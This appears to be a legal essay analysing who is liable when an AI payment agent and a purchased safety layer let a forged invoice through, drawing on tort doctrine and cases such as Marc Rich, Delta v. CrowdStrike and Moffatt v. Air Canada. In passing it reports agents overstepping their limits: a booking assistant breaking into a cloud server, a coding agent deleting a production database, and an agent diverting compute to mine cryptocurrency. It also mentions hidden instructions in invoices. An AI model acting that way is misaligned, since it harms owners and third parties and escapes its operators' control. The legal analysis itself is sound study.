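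### Whether buying a safety layer is reasonable care

IMDA's members generally thought that a party falls short of reasonable care if it puts too few safeguards on what it controls. Buying a reputable safety layer therefore helps show that the accounting firm took reasonable care, but only for the risks the layer checks.

According to A&O Shearman, the taskforce thought a professional who fails to investigate an AI system and confirm that it suits the task would probably be in breach, particularly if the system is new or its vendor untested. Failing to have a human oversee the system's output is also likely to be negligent. A good reputation eases doubts about the vendor but has little bearing on whether the product suits the task. The safety layers described earlier look for listed threats and do not compare an invoice's bank account with the supplier's payment history. A firm that read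 the manual knew about this gap, and a firm that didn't read it can hardly show that it investigated the product.

Herbosch contrasts a deployer that uses AI as an extra check on its own work with one that relies on AI entirely. He thinks the first may be more careful than somebody who uses no AI. He would judge the second by how closely it supervised the system and whether it could assess the system's reasoning. The accounting firm's safety layer checked another machine's work, which weakens any argument that the firm used it as an extra check on its own. One automated system proposed the payment, a second approved it, and nobody at the firm compared the account numbers. Unless the firm had some other control on payments, relying on the layer alone looks careless.

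Buying a safety layer can even hurt the firm, since it suggests that the firm knew its agent might cause harm. But going without one may become harder to defend. The taskforce thought that a professional could be negligent for not using AI where a competent colleague would have, and the same reasoning could apply to safety layers once most firms have one.

The employee who typed the instruction has probably done nothing wrong. For Alice, the group suggested the standard of a "reasonable non-technical user", and members worried that constant monitoring would be a large burden. Under IMDA's annex, skipping a required review is a user error. If the firm's rules required the employee to check new bank details and the employee ignored them, the employee would be in breach. The client would still normally sue the firm, because an employer is liable for its employees' negligence at work.

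IMDA's members disagreed about how much to expect of model providers. Some would limit the providers' responsibility to general risks such as invented facts and adversarial prompts, leaving the risks of a particular use to the deployer. Others thought developers had the most control over their models and should do more. Even on the stricter view, it is hard to say what the model provider did wrong here. The model followed an honest instruction and paid what looked like an overdue invoice. The client would have a better argument if the invoice had contained hidden instructions that a well-trained model would have resisted.

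Herbosch says software developers must make reliable software and tell customers how to use it reliably, and both duties can be applied to the vendor. The layer did what its manual described, so the client has a weak claim under the first duty. The claim under the second is stronger if the vendor's sales staff knew that the firm wanted to stop payment fraud but did not mention that the product could not recognise a changed account number. The vendor's advice on the threshold matters too. Herbosch points out that when software reads medical scans, a missed tumour is usually worse than a false alarm, although too many false alarms make the software useless. A vendor would therefore struggle to defend recommending its most lenient setting for an agent that moves large sums.

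### Weighing what a precaution costs

American lawyers often explain reasonable care with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Leaving out the precaution is careless if

B < P × L

Suppose it would cost the accounting firm $2,000 a year to have someone phone the supplier before each large payment. Without these calls, the firm has a 2% chance each year of losing $180,000 to a forged invoice, which is an expected loss of 0.02 × $180,000, or $3,600 a year. The calls cost less than that, so skipping them looks careless.

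This assumes that the calls would stop every forgery. If they stopped three-quarters, they would save $2,700 a year and still be worth making, but if they stopped only half, they would save $1,800 and the firm could reasonably decide against them. The result depends just as much on the probability of fraud. If the calls were perfectly effective, their cost would equal the expected loss they prevent at a yearly risk of about 1.1%, or one such fraud every ninety years.

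A safety layer changes P. If the layer already caught half of all forged invoices, the remaining risk would be 1% a year, an expected loss of $1,800. The firm could then skip the calls and defend that decision. But a layer that cannot recognise an ordinary forgery leaves the risk at 2%, and the calls remain worthwhile. The firm's best defence therefore depends on how often its layer misses this kind of fraud. The firm probably never asked for that figure, and the vendor may not have it.

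The firm's choice of which payments to confirm also matters. Herbosch warns of "alert fatigue", in which people who must keep overriding warnings start to ignore the important ones. If an employee had to confirm two hundred small payments a day, the cost would rise and the employee would probably catch fewer forgeries. Confirming only large payments, or payments to new accounts, avoids most of both problems.

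Courts seldom have figures as neat as these, but they may not need them in the case of the deleted family photographs. Nobody can say what the photographs were worth, but the storage service could have asked the owner to confirm the deletion, or kept deleted files for thirty days, at very little cost per customer.

### Whether "allow" breaks the chain of causation

A careless party is usually liable only if the loss would not have happened without its carelessness. The firm meets this test easily, since a call to the real supplier would have exposed the forgery. The vendor meets it only if a careful vendor's layer would have blocked the payment and the firm's system would have enforced the block. If the firm had left the layer in a mode that only records threats, a better detector would not have stopped the payment.

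When two successive safeguards fail through carelessness, both failures can meet the test. Either a call by the firm or a block by the vendor would have stopped the payment, so neither can defend itself by arguing that the other could have prevented the loss.

The analysis is harder if the firm used layers from three vendors, blocking a payment only when at least two of them flagged it, and all three carelessly missed the forgery. Each vendor could say that the payment would have gone through even if its own layer had worked, because only one layer would have flagged it. Under the English law principle of "material contribution", however, it can be enough that each breach contributed to a single harm. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the taskforce saw "no reason in principle" why courts could not apply this to AI.

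The firm might still argue that the vendor's "allow" was a new and independent cause that broke the chain between the firm's mistake and the client's loss. This will probably fail, because the firm's own agent proposed the payment and the vendor merely failed to stop it. The firm also knew, or could have found out, when it bought the layer that it would sometimes miss bad payments. Herbosch expects such arguments to matter little in AI cases, because American law can hold a party negligent for making somebody else's negligence possible. In his example, Tesla blames the driver after an accident in a semi-autonomous car, but the same reasoning should apply when the user of a product blames its vendor. It should also prevent a vendor with a faulty product from escaping liability simply because the firm ought to have telephoned the supplier.

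Herbosch notes that in English law, a later party's gross negligence can relieve an earlier careless party of liability. The vendor might be grossly negligent if it knowingly left in place a fault that turned blocks into approvals. To escape liability on this ground, the firm would still have to show that a working layer would have blocked this invoice.

The fraudster's crime may also break the chain of causation. The taskforce compared AI developers to a knife manufacturer, which is generally not liable for a stabbing because the criminal made an independent decision. It made an exception for a party that could and should have prevented the misuse. The reason for that exception seems to apply to an accounting firm that pays clients' bills, since guarding against forged invoices is part of its work.

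A deployer may sometimes be liable even if it was careful. In the taskforce's example, a hospital trust uses another company's diagnostic tool, and a fault in the tool harms a patient. The trust could be liable despite having taken all reasonable steps, because it cannot delegate its duty to keep patients safe. It would then have to seek a contribution from the tool's developer. Hospitals and employers are the standard examples of parties that owe such duties, and a court might well refuse to extend them to an accountant and a purely financial loss. If it did extend them, the firm would not be protected against the client's claim by having chosen its safety layer carefully.

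Lawyers can settle causation quickly in a hypothetical because they write the facts. The Singapore group knew that the browser tool had worked and could read the assistant's reasoning, though members doubted whether they could trust it to explain why the assistant acted. In a real dispute, the parties would be arguing about these facts. The taskforce suggested that experts could rerun an event with different inputs or guardrails, and that courts could draw inferences against a party that failed to keep records. But it accepted, as the Law Gazette reported, that "liability gaps" may emerge where nobody can prove why an autonomous system made a decision.

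### Whether anyone can foresee what an agent will do

A careless party is liable only for the types of harm it could reasonably have foreseen. Lawyers call other losses too remote. The party generally doesn't need to have foreseen exactly how the harm would come about. IMDA gives the example of a company whose trading agent steals from other users' accounts. The company may not have expected theft, but it should have expected that a trading agent could cause financial loss.

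On this approach, remoteness is not a serious obstacle in the payment case. Anybody who builds, checks or runs an agent that pays bills can foresee that it might send money to the wrong account. Deleted files in a storage service are foreseeable too. The client may have more difficulty recovering indirect losses, for example if the missing $180,000 caused it to lose a valuable contract.

Alice's case is harder because breaking into a server is very different from booking a class. Some members of the Singapore group answered that everyone in the industry knows agents behave in unexpected ways, so anyone who develops, deploys or uses one has foreseen the unpredictability itself and accepted the risk. They added that an agent's freedom to act is often a design choice.

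This argument would make every harm foreseeable, because it counts "something unexpected" as a foreseeable type of harm, and the requirement would no longer limit liability. IMDA's paper makes a similar point, that foreseeability will remain a problem until somebody defines the type of harm more narrowly. The taskforce's test, whether acts "of the kind" were foreseeable, leaves judges to decide how broadly to describe the kind. A judge will probably find what happened in Alice's case foreseeable if they describe it as "an agent gets round an obstacle to finish its task", but may not if they describe it as "a booking assistant hacks a cloud provider".

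A company that deploys an AI agent after reports of similar agents causing harm will have trouble calling the same kind of harm unforeseeable. IMDA mentions a coding agent that deleted a company's production database and another agent that diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency.

Abungu's *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (2026) offers a narrower version of the argument for American law. Developers often choose accuracy and efficiency over systems that people can understand and predict, and Abungu argues that they shouldn't then be able to use the resulting unpredictability as a defense. Abungu also argues that courts should accept, as a general category, that autonomous agents may injure people through malfunction, misuse or misalignment. The proposal covers only personal injury, so it would not help the accounting firm's client. It also fits developers better than guardrail vendors,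 which inspect an agent that someone else designed.

Herbosch is less worried because he assumes that current AI systems perform specific tasks, which makes the likely harms easy to list. He accepts that more autonomous systems could change this. His assumption is already weaker for an assistant that can operate any program on a computer, but it still holds for an agent that only pays invoices.

### Dividing the $180,000

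If the client recovers everything from the firm, the firm will want the other three parties to pay their shares. On the original facts, it would probably get nothing from them, because it is the only one of the four that was clearly careless.

Small changes in the facts would change each party's share. If the vendor's staff had assured the firm that the layer would verify payment destinations, and the firm had stopped its telephone calls as a result, both would be at fault. If the vendor owed the client a duty and a court put the vendor's share at 40%, the court would order the vendor to contribute $72,000, although the contract's cap might reduce that to $24,000. If instead the firm had switched off the relevant detector against the vendor's advice, the vendor would have a good case for paying nothing. If the forged invoice had contained hidden instructions that both a badly trained model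 and a badly tested detector missed, the model provider and the vendor might each owe something.

The client's own conduct can also reduce the award. Under the English rule on contributory negligence, quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, a court may cut damages by what it thinks "just and equitable" given the claimant's share of responsibility. If the client had ignored a warning about the forged invoice and forwarded it to the firm, a court might reduce the award by a quarter, to $135,000. The taskforce thought such reductions more likely in commercial cases, so a court is less likely to reduce the photograph owner's damages for not having backups.

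All these percentages are guesses, and a hypothetical case can't provide better ones. IMDA's members broadly agreed that responsibility should follow control, information and closeness to the user, but they gave no percentages for Alice's case. A judge would want evidence from witnesses and records about who chose the threshold, what the salesperson promised, and how often the detector had missed similar invoices. Even with that evidence, two reasonable judges could divide the loss differently.

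### Placing the loss on the cheapest preventer

Economists propose a simpler rule, which puts the loss on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi called this party the "cheapest cost avoider". If it has to pay for the harm, it will spend money on prevention as long as each dollar saves more than a dollar of expected loss. Herbosch uses similar reasoning to support strict liability for parties best placed to weigh a product's costs and benefits. Making the victim bear the loss achieves little when the victim, like the accounting firm's client, may not even know that an agent is involved.

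Which party can prevent harm most cheaply depends on the kind of harm. For an ordinary forged invoice, it is probably the firm, which has the supplier's telephone number and payment history. For hidden instructions, it may well be the vendor, which sees attacks on many customers and can improve its detector for all of them. A $100,000 improvement, spread across five hundred customers, would cost $200 each.

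The main reply is that several parties can often each prevent part of the harm. Suppose the vendor could build a check that compares every payment with past payments to the same supplier, at a cost of $600 a year per customer. The firm would spend another $300 a year supplying its payment history and keeping it up to date. If this check caught 90% of forged invoices, it would save $3,240 a year for $900. With the remaining $360 of expected loss, the total would be $1,260, still less than $2,000 of telephone calls. But the check works only if both companies do their part, and if either one bore the whole loss, the other would have little reason to do so.

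The two companies could solve this by contract, with the firm paying the vendor extra for the check. Some economists would therefore say it hardly matters which company the law first makes bear the loss. Herbosch doubts that such bargains work well for AI, because buyers cannot see how reliable the systems are and developers cannot fully predict them. He concludes that the law should give every party that can affect the risk some reason to be careful. Negligence combined with contribution does this in principle, but it leads to a long argument over who did what.

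The Singapore group disagreed about whether strict liability would be better. Most members thought contract and negligence could handle many cases, but they also expected claimants to have serious difficulty proving them. Supporters of strict liability wanted to spare victims that difficulty. In one version, a victim could claim from any of a defined group of companies, which would then settle their shares among themselves. In another, the law would name one company to pay first.

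Opponents of strict liability worried about open-ended liability for agents whose harms could spread widely, and about treating a company that invested in guardrails the same as one that did not. They also worried that users might become careless if someone else always paid. Others answered that even a careful company chose to deploy an agent it knew was unpredictable. Possible compromises included limiting strict liability to high-risk uses or consumer cases, capping damages, and shifting the burden of proof instead.

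The group gave the model developer, the company that builds the agent, and the deployer as an example of companies that might share strict liability, again leaving out the guardrail vendor. If a legislature copied that list, the accounting firm would have to repay its client even if it had been careful, but the client would still have to prove that the guardrail vendor was negligent in approving the payment.

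## What courts have decided about checkers, deployers and AI suppliers

No court appears to have decided whether the vendor of an AI safety layer is liable for a harmful action that its product approved. The closest precedents are older cases about people and companies that check others' work, such as ship surveyors, aircraft inspectors and certifiers of medical devices. In those cases an outsider sued the checker after a bad approval, as the accounting firm's client might sue the guardrail vendor. In most of the recent cases about security software and AI, the court has only decided whether the lawsuit may continue.

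### Section 324A and its three routes

The main American rule for checkers is section 324A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts. The Restatement is a summary of the law written by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and lawyers. It binds nobody until a state's courts adopt it, but many have adopted this section, including those of Kansas, which set out its wording in Kansas Courts' *Roe v. Kansas Dept. of SRS*. It covers anyone who undertakes to provide a service to another, paid or unpaid, that they should recognise as necessary to protect a third person "or his things". If they do the work carelessly and the third person suffers physical harm, they are liable if any one of the following is also true:

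- their carelessness increased the risk of the harm;
- they had taken on a duty that their customer owed to the third person;
- the harm happened because the customer or the third person relied on their work.

Suppose a landlord hires an inspector to check a lift, and the inspector overlooks a worn cable that later injures a tenant. The tenant can't easily use the first route, because the cable would have been just as worn without the inspection. The newer version of the rule, from 2012, expressly requires the risk to exceed what would have existed without the service. The tenant can use the second route if the landlord had handed over responsibility for lift safety to the inspector, and the third if the landlord had stopped making monthly checks because the inspector was coming.

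In *Huggins v. Aetna Casualty & Surety Company* (1980), the Georgia Supreme Court adopted section 324A in a dispute over an insurer's safety inspections. Georgia's lower courts had disagreed about whether an employer's reliance on an inspection was enough or the injured worker had to have relied on it personally. Under section 324A, the employer's reliance is enough. This rule matters for safety layers because the people whose money or files they protect have usually never heard of them.

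A California case is closer still, since it involved a hired adviser who worked only for the business. In *Peredia v. HR Mobile Services* (2018), the trial court had ruled that a safety consultant owed no duty to its client's workers, but the California Court of Appeal disagreed on the law. According to a summary by the law firm Severson & Werson, such a consultant should realise that its services are for the workers' protection, and it can owe them a duty even if it has not taken over all of the employer's safety obligations. A guardrail vendor in California therefore couldn't avoid a duty under section 324A merely by showing that the deployer kept some responsibility for safety.

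The claimant must first show that the checker took on the right kind of task. Kansas courts have required evidence that the defendant not only acted but also affirmatively assumed an obligation or intended to benefit someone else. In the Pennsylvania Superior Court's *Reeser v. NGK North American, Inc* (2011), an engineering firm had measured emissions from a beryllium plant in 1971 and 1982, found them above the legal limit, and told the plant's owners but not the neighbours. A neighbour who became ill sued under section 324A, and the trial court ruled for the engineers without a trial. A vendor whose product only records threats for the deployer to read looks rather like those engineers, while one whose product blocks actions looks more like somebody hired to protect people.

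### A seal on a pair of shoes

In March 1966, a shopper named Hanberry bought some shoes, slipped in them on her vinyl kitchen floor the same day, and was severely injured. The shoes carried the seal of *Good Housekeeping*, a Hearst magazine that told readers it made sure the products it advertised were good ones. Hanberry said that she bought the shoes because of the seal, and that Hearst had tested them carelessly or not at all.

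The trial court dismissed Hanberry's claims against Hearst, but in *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp* (1969) the California Court of Appeal revived the claim for negligent misrepresentation. The court reasoned that Hearst had lent its reputation to the shoes for its own profit, and that its seal was meant to persuade people to buy them. Hearst therefore had to take ordinary care in awarding the seal, even though it had no contract with the buyers. Hearst also pointed out that the seal promised only a replacement or refund, but the court said this promise did not limit what Hearst owed for a bodily injury.

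The court refused to hold Hearst strictly liable because Hearst had neither made nor supplied the shoes. Hearst had also never claimed to inspect every pair, so the court reasoned that it should not be liable for a manufacturing defect in a single pair. A guardrail vendor could similarly argue that it did not build the agent, but the reasoning about inspection would not help it much because its product inspects each tool call it receives.

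The court ruled only on the written complaint. It did not decide whether the shoes were dangerous or whether Hearst had been careless, and it thought Hearst's argument that everybody knows new soles are slippery might have merit. California judges have read the decision narrowly. In *Walters v. Seventeen Magazine* (1987), the California Court of Appeal rejected a claim against a magazine that had merely carried an advertisement for tampons. It noted that *Hanberry* was the only reported California decision to hold a publisher liable for a product advertised in its magazine.

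### A ship, an aircraft and a breast implant

In *Marc Rich v. Bishop Rock* (1995), a ship carrying lead and zinc developed a crack in its hull and anchored off Puerto Rico. A surveyor from a classification society, a body that certifies ships as sound, first called for permanent repairs but agreed to temporary ones after the shipowner objected. The welding failed soon after the ship sailed, and the ship sank about a week later with cargo worth some $6 million. Because the law limited the shipowner's liability, the cargo's owners recovered only $500,000 from the shipowner, and they sued the society for the rest.

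The House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, assumed that the surveyor had been careless and that the loss was foreseeable. It still held, by four to one, that the society owed the cargo's owners no duty. Lord Steyn reasoned that the shipowner was primarily responsible for the ship and that the surveyor had played only a secondary part. An international convention already divided such losses between shipowners and cargo owners, who bought insurance on that basis, and a claim against the surveyor would have disrupted this system. The society was also a non-profit that worked for safety at sea, and nothing suggested that the cargo's owners had known about the survey.

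Three years later, in *Perrett v. Collins*, the English Court of Appeal reached the opposite result for an aircraft inspector. Collins had built a light aircraft from a kit and fitted a gearbox that did not suit the propeller. An inspector working for the Popular Flying Association certified the aircraft as fit to fly, and it crashed on a test flight, injuring a passenger. The court held that both the inspector and the association owed the passenger a duty of care. The aircraft could not lawfully have flown without the certificate, and the court saw no reason to extend *Marc Rich* from lost cargo to an injured person. The passenger did not have to prove he had relied on the certificate. The court again ruled on assumed facts, so it did not establish that the inspector had been careless.

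*Schmitt v. TÜV Rheinland* was about how much a certifier has to check. Elisabeth Schmitt received breast implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed after French authorities discovered that the manufacturer, PIP, had used industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, had approved PIP's quality system, an approval PIP needed to sell the implants in the European Union. Schmitt claimed €40,000 from TÜV.

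The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that the certification rules exist to protect patients, but that national law decides whether a patient can sue the certifier. It also held that TÜV had no general duty to make surprise visits, test the implants or examine PIP's business records. But if TÜV had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all necessary steps to meet its obligations. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim later that year because TÜV had received no such evidence. In France, however, the Paris Court of Appeal held TÜV liable to other women with PIP implants in 2021.

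The German result would be useful to a guardrail vendor because TÜV checked a quality system and did not test the silicone, much as a safety layer looks for listed threats and does not compare bank accounts. But the vendor's position would weaken if customers had repeatedly reported that forged invoices were getting through, or if its own logs showed a detector failing, because it would then resemble a certifier that had received a warning.

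| Case | Harm | Did the victim rely on the check? | Could the checker prevent the use? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hanberry* | Bodily injury | Yes, according to her complaint | No, it could only refuse its seal | Duty owed |
| *Marc Rich* | Lost cargo | No | In practice, by refusing to keep the ship in class | No duty |
| *Perrett* | Bodily injury | Proof not required | Yes, by refusing the certificate | Duty owed |
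| *Schmitt* | Surgery to remove implants | Not the deciding issue | Yes, by refusing approval | Claim failed in Germany because TÜV had breached no obligation |

Whether someone was physically injured explains more of these results than any other factor. Control over the use does not explain them on its own, since the ship's surveyor had a good deal of control and the magazine had almost none. Reliance mattered in *Hanberry* because the seal was Hearst's only connection to the shopper. The inspector in *Perrett* had a stronger connection through the power to ground the aircraft.

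A safety layer that blocks payments has some of the aircraft inspector's power, but the deployer grants that power and can remove it by changing the settings. Neither Collins nor PIP could legally overrule the checker in that way. The argument for liability based on control is therefore strongest against a vendor whose layer was set to block and whose customer could not easily bypass it.

### Why outsiders seldom recover lost money

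The client in the payment case has lost only money. Judges are wary of such claims because one careless statement can cause financial losses to many people. In the classic American case, *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender had relied on an auditor's certificate and sued the auditor for negligence. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class", and the negligence claim failed.

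Section 324A does not cover these losses because it applies only to physical harm, and the *Hanberry* rule has the same limit. In *Leining v. Foster Poultry Farms* (2021), a shopper complained that an animal welfare organisation had wrongly certified chicken as humanely raised. According to Severson & Werson, she could not use the *Hanberry* rule because she had suffered no physical injury. California recognises another kind of negligent misrepresentation that covers financial loss, but only for a limited group of people whom the speaker meant to inform or influence.

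That second rule has helped some victims of careless checkers. In *Glanzer v. Shepard* (1922), also written by Cardozo, a seller of beans hired public weighers, who certified too high a weight and sent a copy of the certificate to the buyer. The buyer overpaid and recovered the difference from the weighers. The weighers knew who would use their certificate, for which transaction, and roughly how much money was at stake, whereas the auditor in *Ultramares* knew none of these things precisely.

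California courts have sometimes gone further. In *Biakanja v. Irving* (1958), a notary botched a will, and the California Supreme Court let the intended beneficiary recover despite having no contract with the notary. The *Hanberry* court quoted the factors from that case, which include how far the transaction was meant to affect the claimant, how foreseeable and certain the harm was, how closely the defendant's conduct was connected with it, and whether liability would prevent future harm. But in *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), the California Supreme Court held that an auditor generally owes a duty of care in negligence only to its client. Investors could sue for negligent misrepresentation only if the auditor had meant its report to influence them.

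Auditors are probably the best comparison for a guardrail vendor in a case about money. Both check someone else's records for a fixed fee, depend heavily on what the customer shows them, and can miss a fraud that costs many times the fee. But an auditor signs a report that outsiders may read, while a safety layer's verdict goes to software and is usually only logged.

### Delta's suit against its security vendor

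An "economic loss rule" also applies between companies that have a contract. TechRadar's *Delta's lawsuit against CrowdStrike to go ahead after okay from Judge* explains that Georgia's version generally prevents a party from suing in tort for purely financial losses that arise from a contract. The idea is that the parties have already agreed who bears those losses and shouldn't be able to escape that agreement by claiming negligence.

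Delta's suit against CrowdStrike, a security vendor, tests this rule. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed more than eight million Windows computers. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights and put its losses at over $500 million. On 16 May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe of the Fulton County Superior Court let part of the case continue.

Delta's gross negligence claim against CrowdStrike survived. According to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* (2025), Delta alleged that CrowdStrike had released the update to all its customers at once with almost no testing, and the judge noted that CrowdStrike's own president had publicly said the company did something "horribly wrong". Delta's computer trespass claim also survived, because Delta said it had chosen not to receive automatic updates. Delta had already withdrawn its product liability claim.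 CRN reports that the judge dismissed the fraud claim, but the passage it quotes covers only misrepresentations made before the parties signed their June 2022 contract, which may leave room for a narrower claim about later ones.

The judge was less receptive to Delta's attempts to avoid the economic loss rule. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* (2025) reports that she described both companies as sophisticated businesses that could have agreed not to apply the rule. In FOX 5 Atlanta's *Delta allowed to proceed with lawsuit against CrowdStrike over outage*, CrowdStrike said the gross negligence claim survived only because Delta had alleged a "confidential relationship" between the companies. That is CrowdStrike's reading of an order it partly lost, but it suggests that the exception to the rule may be narrow.

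CrowdStrike's lawyer expects the contract to cap any damages in the "single-digit-millions", less than 2% of what Delta says it lost. The judge did not need to decide the amount. Under Georgia's lenient standard, she could dismiss a claim only if it was certain to fail, so her May 2025 ruling is not a finding that CrowdStrike was negligent, grossly or otherwise. The two sides were still exchanging evidence, according to CrowdStrike's report for the quarter to 30 April (CrowdStrike, 2026).

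The ruling still makes a negligence suit a weaker option for the accounting firm when the vendor's warranty offers only correction or a refund. In a state with a rule like Georgia's, a court may dismiss an ordinary negligence claim between two businesses before it considers whether the vendor was careless. The firm would also find it harder than Delta to allege gross negligence, because CrowdStrike's update broke computers that had been working, while the safety layer only missed a forgery. A vendor that sent all its customers an untested detector would be more like CrowdStrike.

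### Airline passengers against the same vendor

Passengers stranded by the 2024 crash also sued CrowdStrike, arguing that it had been negligent in developing and testing the update. They sought compensation for new flights, hotels, taxis and lost wages. They had no contract with CrowdStrike, so their position was almost the same as that of the accounting firm's client, with the airline in place of the firm.

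In *Del Rio v. CrowdStrike* (2025), the US District Court for the Western District of Texas dismissed a suit by airline passengers without deciding whether a security vendor owes its customers' customers a duty of care. It relied on the Airline Deregulation Act, a federal law that bars states from regulating airlines' prices, routes and services. The court held that this bar covers state negligence law and that the passengers could not avoid it by suing a supplier instead of the airline. The passengers weakened their case by arguing in their complaint that airlines depended heavily on CrowdStrike, which the judge took as evidence that its services were central to air travel.

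The judge added that if vendors were liable for travel disruption, they would probably charge airlines more. Under that statute, this was a reason to dismiss the case. A guardrail vendor could similarly argue that it owes outsiders no duty because liability would raise its prices, but this argument would be weaker, since many economists would want the price of a safety product to reflect the cost of its failures.

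In May 2026, the Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal in *Del Rio v. CrowdStrike* (2026) without giving reasons. The following month, the passengers asked the full court to rehear the case, as Chiem (2026) reported in *Flyers Ask Full 5th Circ. To Rehear CrowdStrike IT Outage Suit*. No similar federal law protects companies that supply accountants or photo storage services, so a court hearing a claim by their customers would have to decide the question of duty, which the Texas judge did not need to decide.

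### Deployers that blamed the software

Courts have had less difficulty with deployers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told a customer that he could buy a ticket and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. Another page of its website contradicted this, and the airline refused to pay. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. It rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and held that the customer had no reason to check one part of the website against another.

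This was a final decision on the merits, which is unusual among AI cases. But it came from a small-claims body whose rulings do not bind other courts, and it concerned a company's statement to its own customer. The customer could recover a purely financial loss because the airline had a direct commercial relationship with the person it misinformed. The accounting firm has the same kind of relationship with its client. California has since barred the "AI did it" defence by statute.

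A German court took a similar approach in June 2026, when it ruled that Google is liable for the summaries its AI writes above search results, according to *AI and Liability* (2026) by the security expert Bruce Schneier. Google argued that users could check the answers themselves and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected both arguments and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities". Schneier discusses what would follow "if the German ruling holds", so other companies can't yet treat it as settled law.

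The German case helps the client against the firm more than against the vendor. The court held Google responsible for words that Google's own system had written and published. A payment made by a deployer's agent is the deployer's own act in much the same sense. The vendor did not write the instruction or send the money, and it communicated its "allow" to nobody outside the system. Still, Google's rejected defence, "don't trust this blindly", resembles the warning in vendors' contracts that no security product is perfect. A court that rejects the argument from Google may also reject it from a vendor, at least when the victim is a consumer.

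A user's permission may not protect an AI supplier. In March 2026 a federal court in California temporarily barred Perplexity's shopping agent from entering customers' Amazon accounts, even though the customers had asked it to. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, the judge thought Amazon was likely to prove unauthorised access because Amazon itself had not agreed. The case is on appeal. By the same reasoning, a safety layer's approval would not authorise an agent to enter another company's computers.

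### A vendor that made decisions for its customers

*Mobley v. Workday* involved a defendant more like a safety-layer vendor. Derek Mobley applied for more than a hundred jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software, was rejected each time, and alleged that the software discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday argued that it was not the employer. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the claims proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent in the legal sense, meaning someone who acts on another's behalf.

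The judge reasoned that employers had allegedly handed Workday a traditional part of hiring, rejecting candidates. According to the complaint, the software took part in the decision by recommending some applicants and rejecting others, rather than simply applying the employers' criteria. In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Neither ruling found that Workday had discriminated.

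A safety layer that blocks payments to anyone not on the deployer's approved list is close to applying the deployer's criteria by rote. A detector that assesses a conversation to determine whether an action is justified is closer to what Mobley alleged, particularly if the vendor trained it and the deployer cannot see how it works. A vendor that advertises more judgement is easier to describe as making decisions for the deployer.

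But the comparison is limited. The federal discrimination laws define "employer" to include an employer's agents, so once Workday counted as an agent, those laws' duties applied to it directly. Negligence law has no such definition. An agent is liable to outsiders for its own torts, but the client would still have to show that the vendor owed it a duty and breached it. Frankfurt Kurnit describes *Mobley* as a sign that AI vendors can be directly liable under an agency framework, which is fair for discrimination claims but has little bearing on a claim over a missed forgery.

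### A model supplier as the maker of a component

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind Character.AI, a service for talking with AI characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. She also sued Google, alleging that it had supplied technology and helped build the underlying model. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed. The judge treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas its characters expressed.

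Google argued that it had not made the app. The judge held that a component maker can be liable if it plays a substantial part in integrating its component into a finished product and the integration makes that product defective. She found that the mother had alleged enough to pursue this claim. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court will decide whether the app was defective or how large a part Google played.

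An ordinary model provider's liability would depend largely on how closely it had worked with the deployer. Selling access to a general-purpose model on standard terms is unlikely to count as taking a substantial part in building a payment agent, but sending engineers to design the agent might. A guardrail vendor could also be liable under this test, because its layer is a component too. Check Point offers to calibrate its detectors on a customer's data, and a vendor that had done this for the storage service would find it harder to argue that it had only supplied a component.

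California's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, may produce more direct guidance on safeguards. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes the suit, in which the state alleges that the company developed and tested powerful models without adequate safeguards or monitoring. The state sued after several alleged cyberattacks involving OpenAI's agents. The allegations are so far unproven and concern a developer's own safeguards, but a ruling on what counts as adequate monitoring would quickly be cited in disputes about monitoring products that companies buy.

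Strict liability for AI makers looks unlikely without new legislation. In the Axios article *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, law professor Ryan Calo said that courts would probably not impose it under current law if they saw AI as socially useful, which would leave victims to prove negligence. Anat Lior, also a law professor, pointed out in the article that courts do not always need to examine how an AI system works internally. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a judge can infer fault from that alone. That inference works less well for a safety layer, because every detector misses some threats and a miss is not in itself a sign of carelessness.

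### The stolen $180,000

The client's best claim is still against the accounting firm. After *Moffatt*, the firm would be unwise to argue that the software was to blame, or that a second piece of software had approved the payment.

The client would probably lose against the vendor in most American states, because neither Section 324A nor *Hanberry* covers the loss. In California the client could invoke the *Biakanja* factors and argue that a layer checking an accountant's payments exists largely to protect clients' money. The harm was also certain and easy to foresee. But *Bily* favors the vendor, and a judge would find little to blame the vendor for when the layer worked as its manual described.

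The client's claim against the vendor would not have much better prospects in England. One of the Lords' reasons in *Marc Rich* would not apply, because no international convention limits what an accountant owes a client, and a commercial vendor could not expect the sympathy they had for a non-profit society. However, the client's loss is purely financial, which makes the claim weaker than one for cargo lost at sea. The client would usually have to show that the vendor had assumed responsibility towards it, and the two have never communicated.

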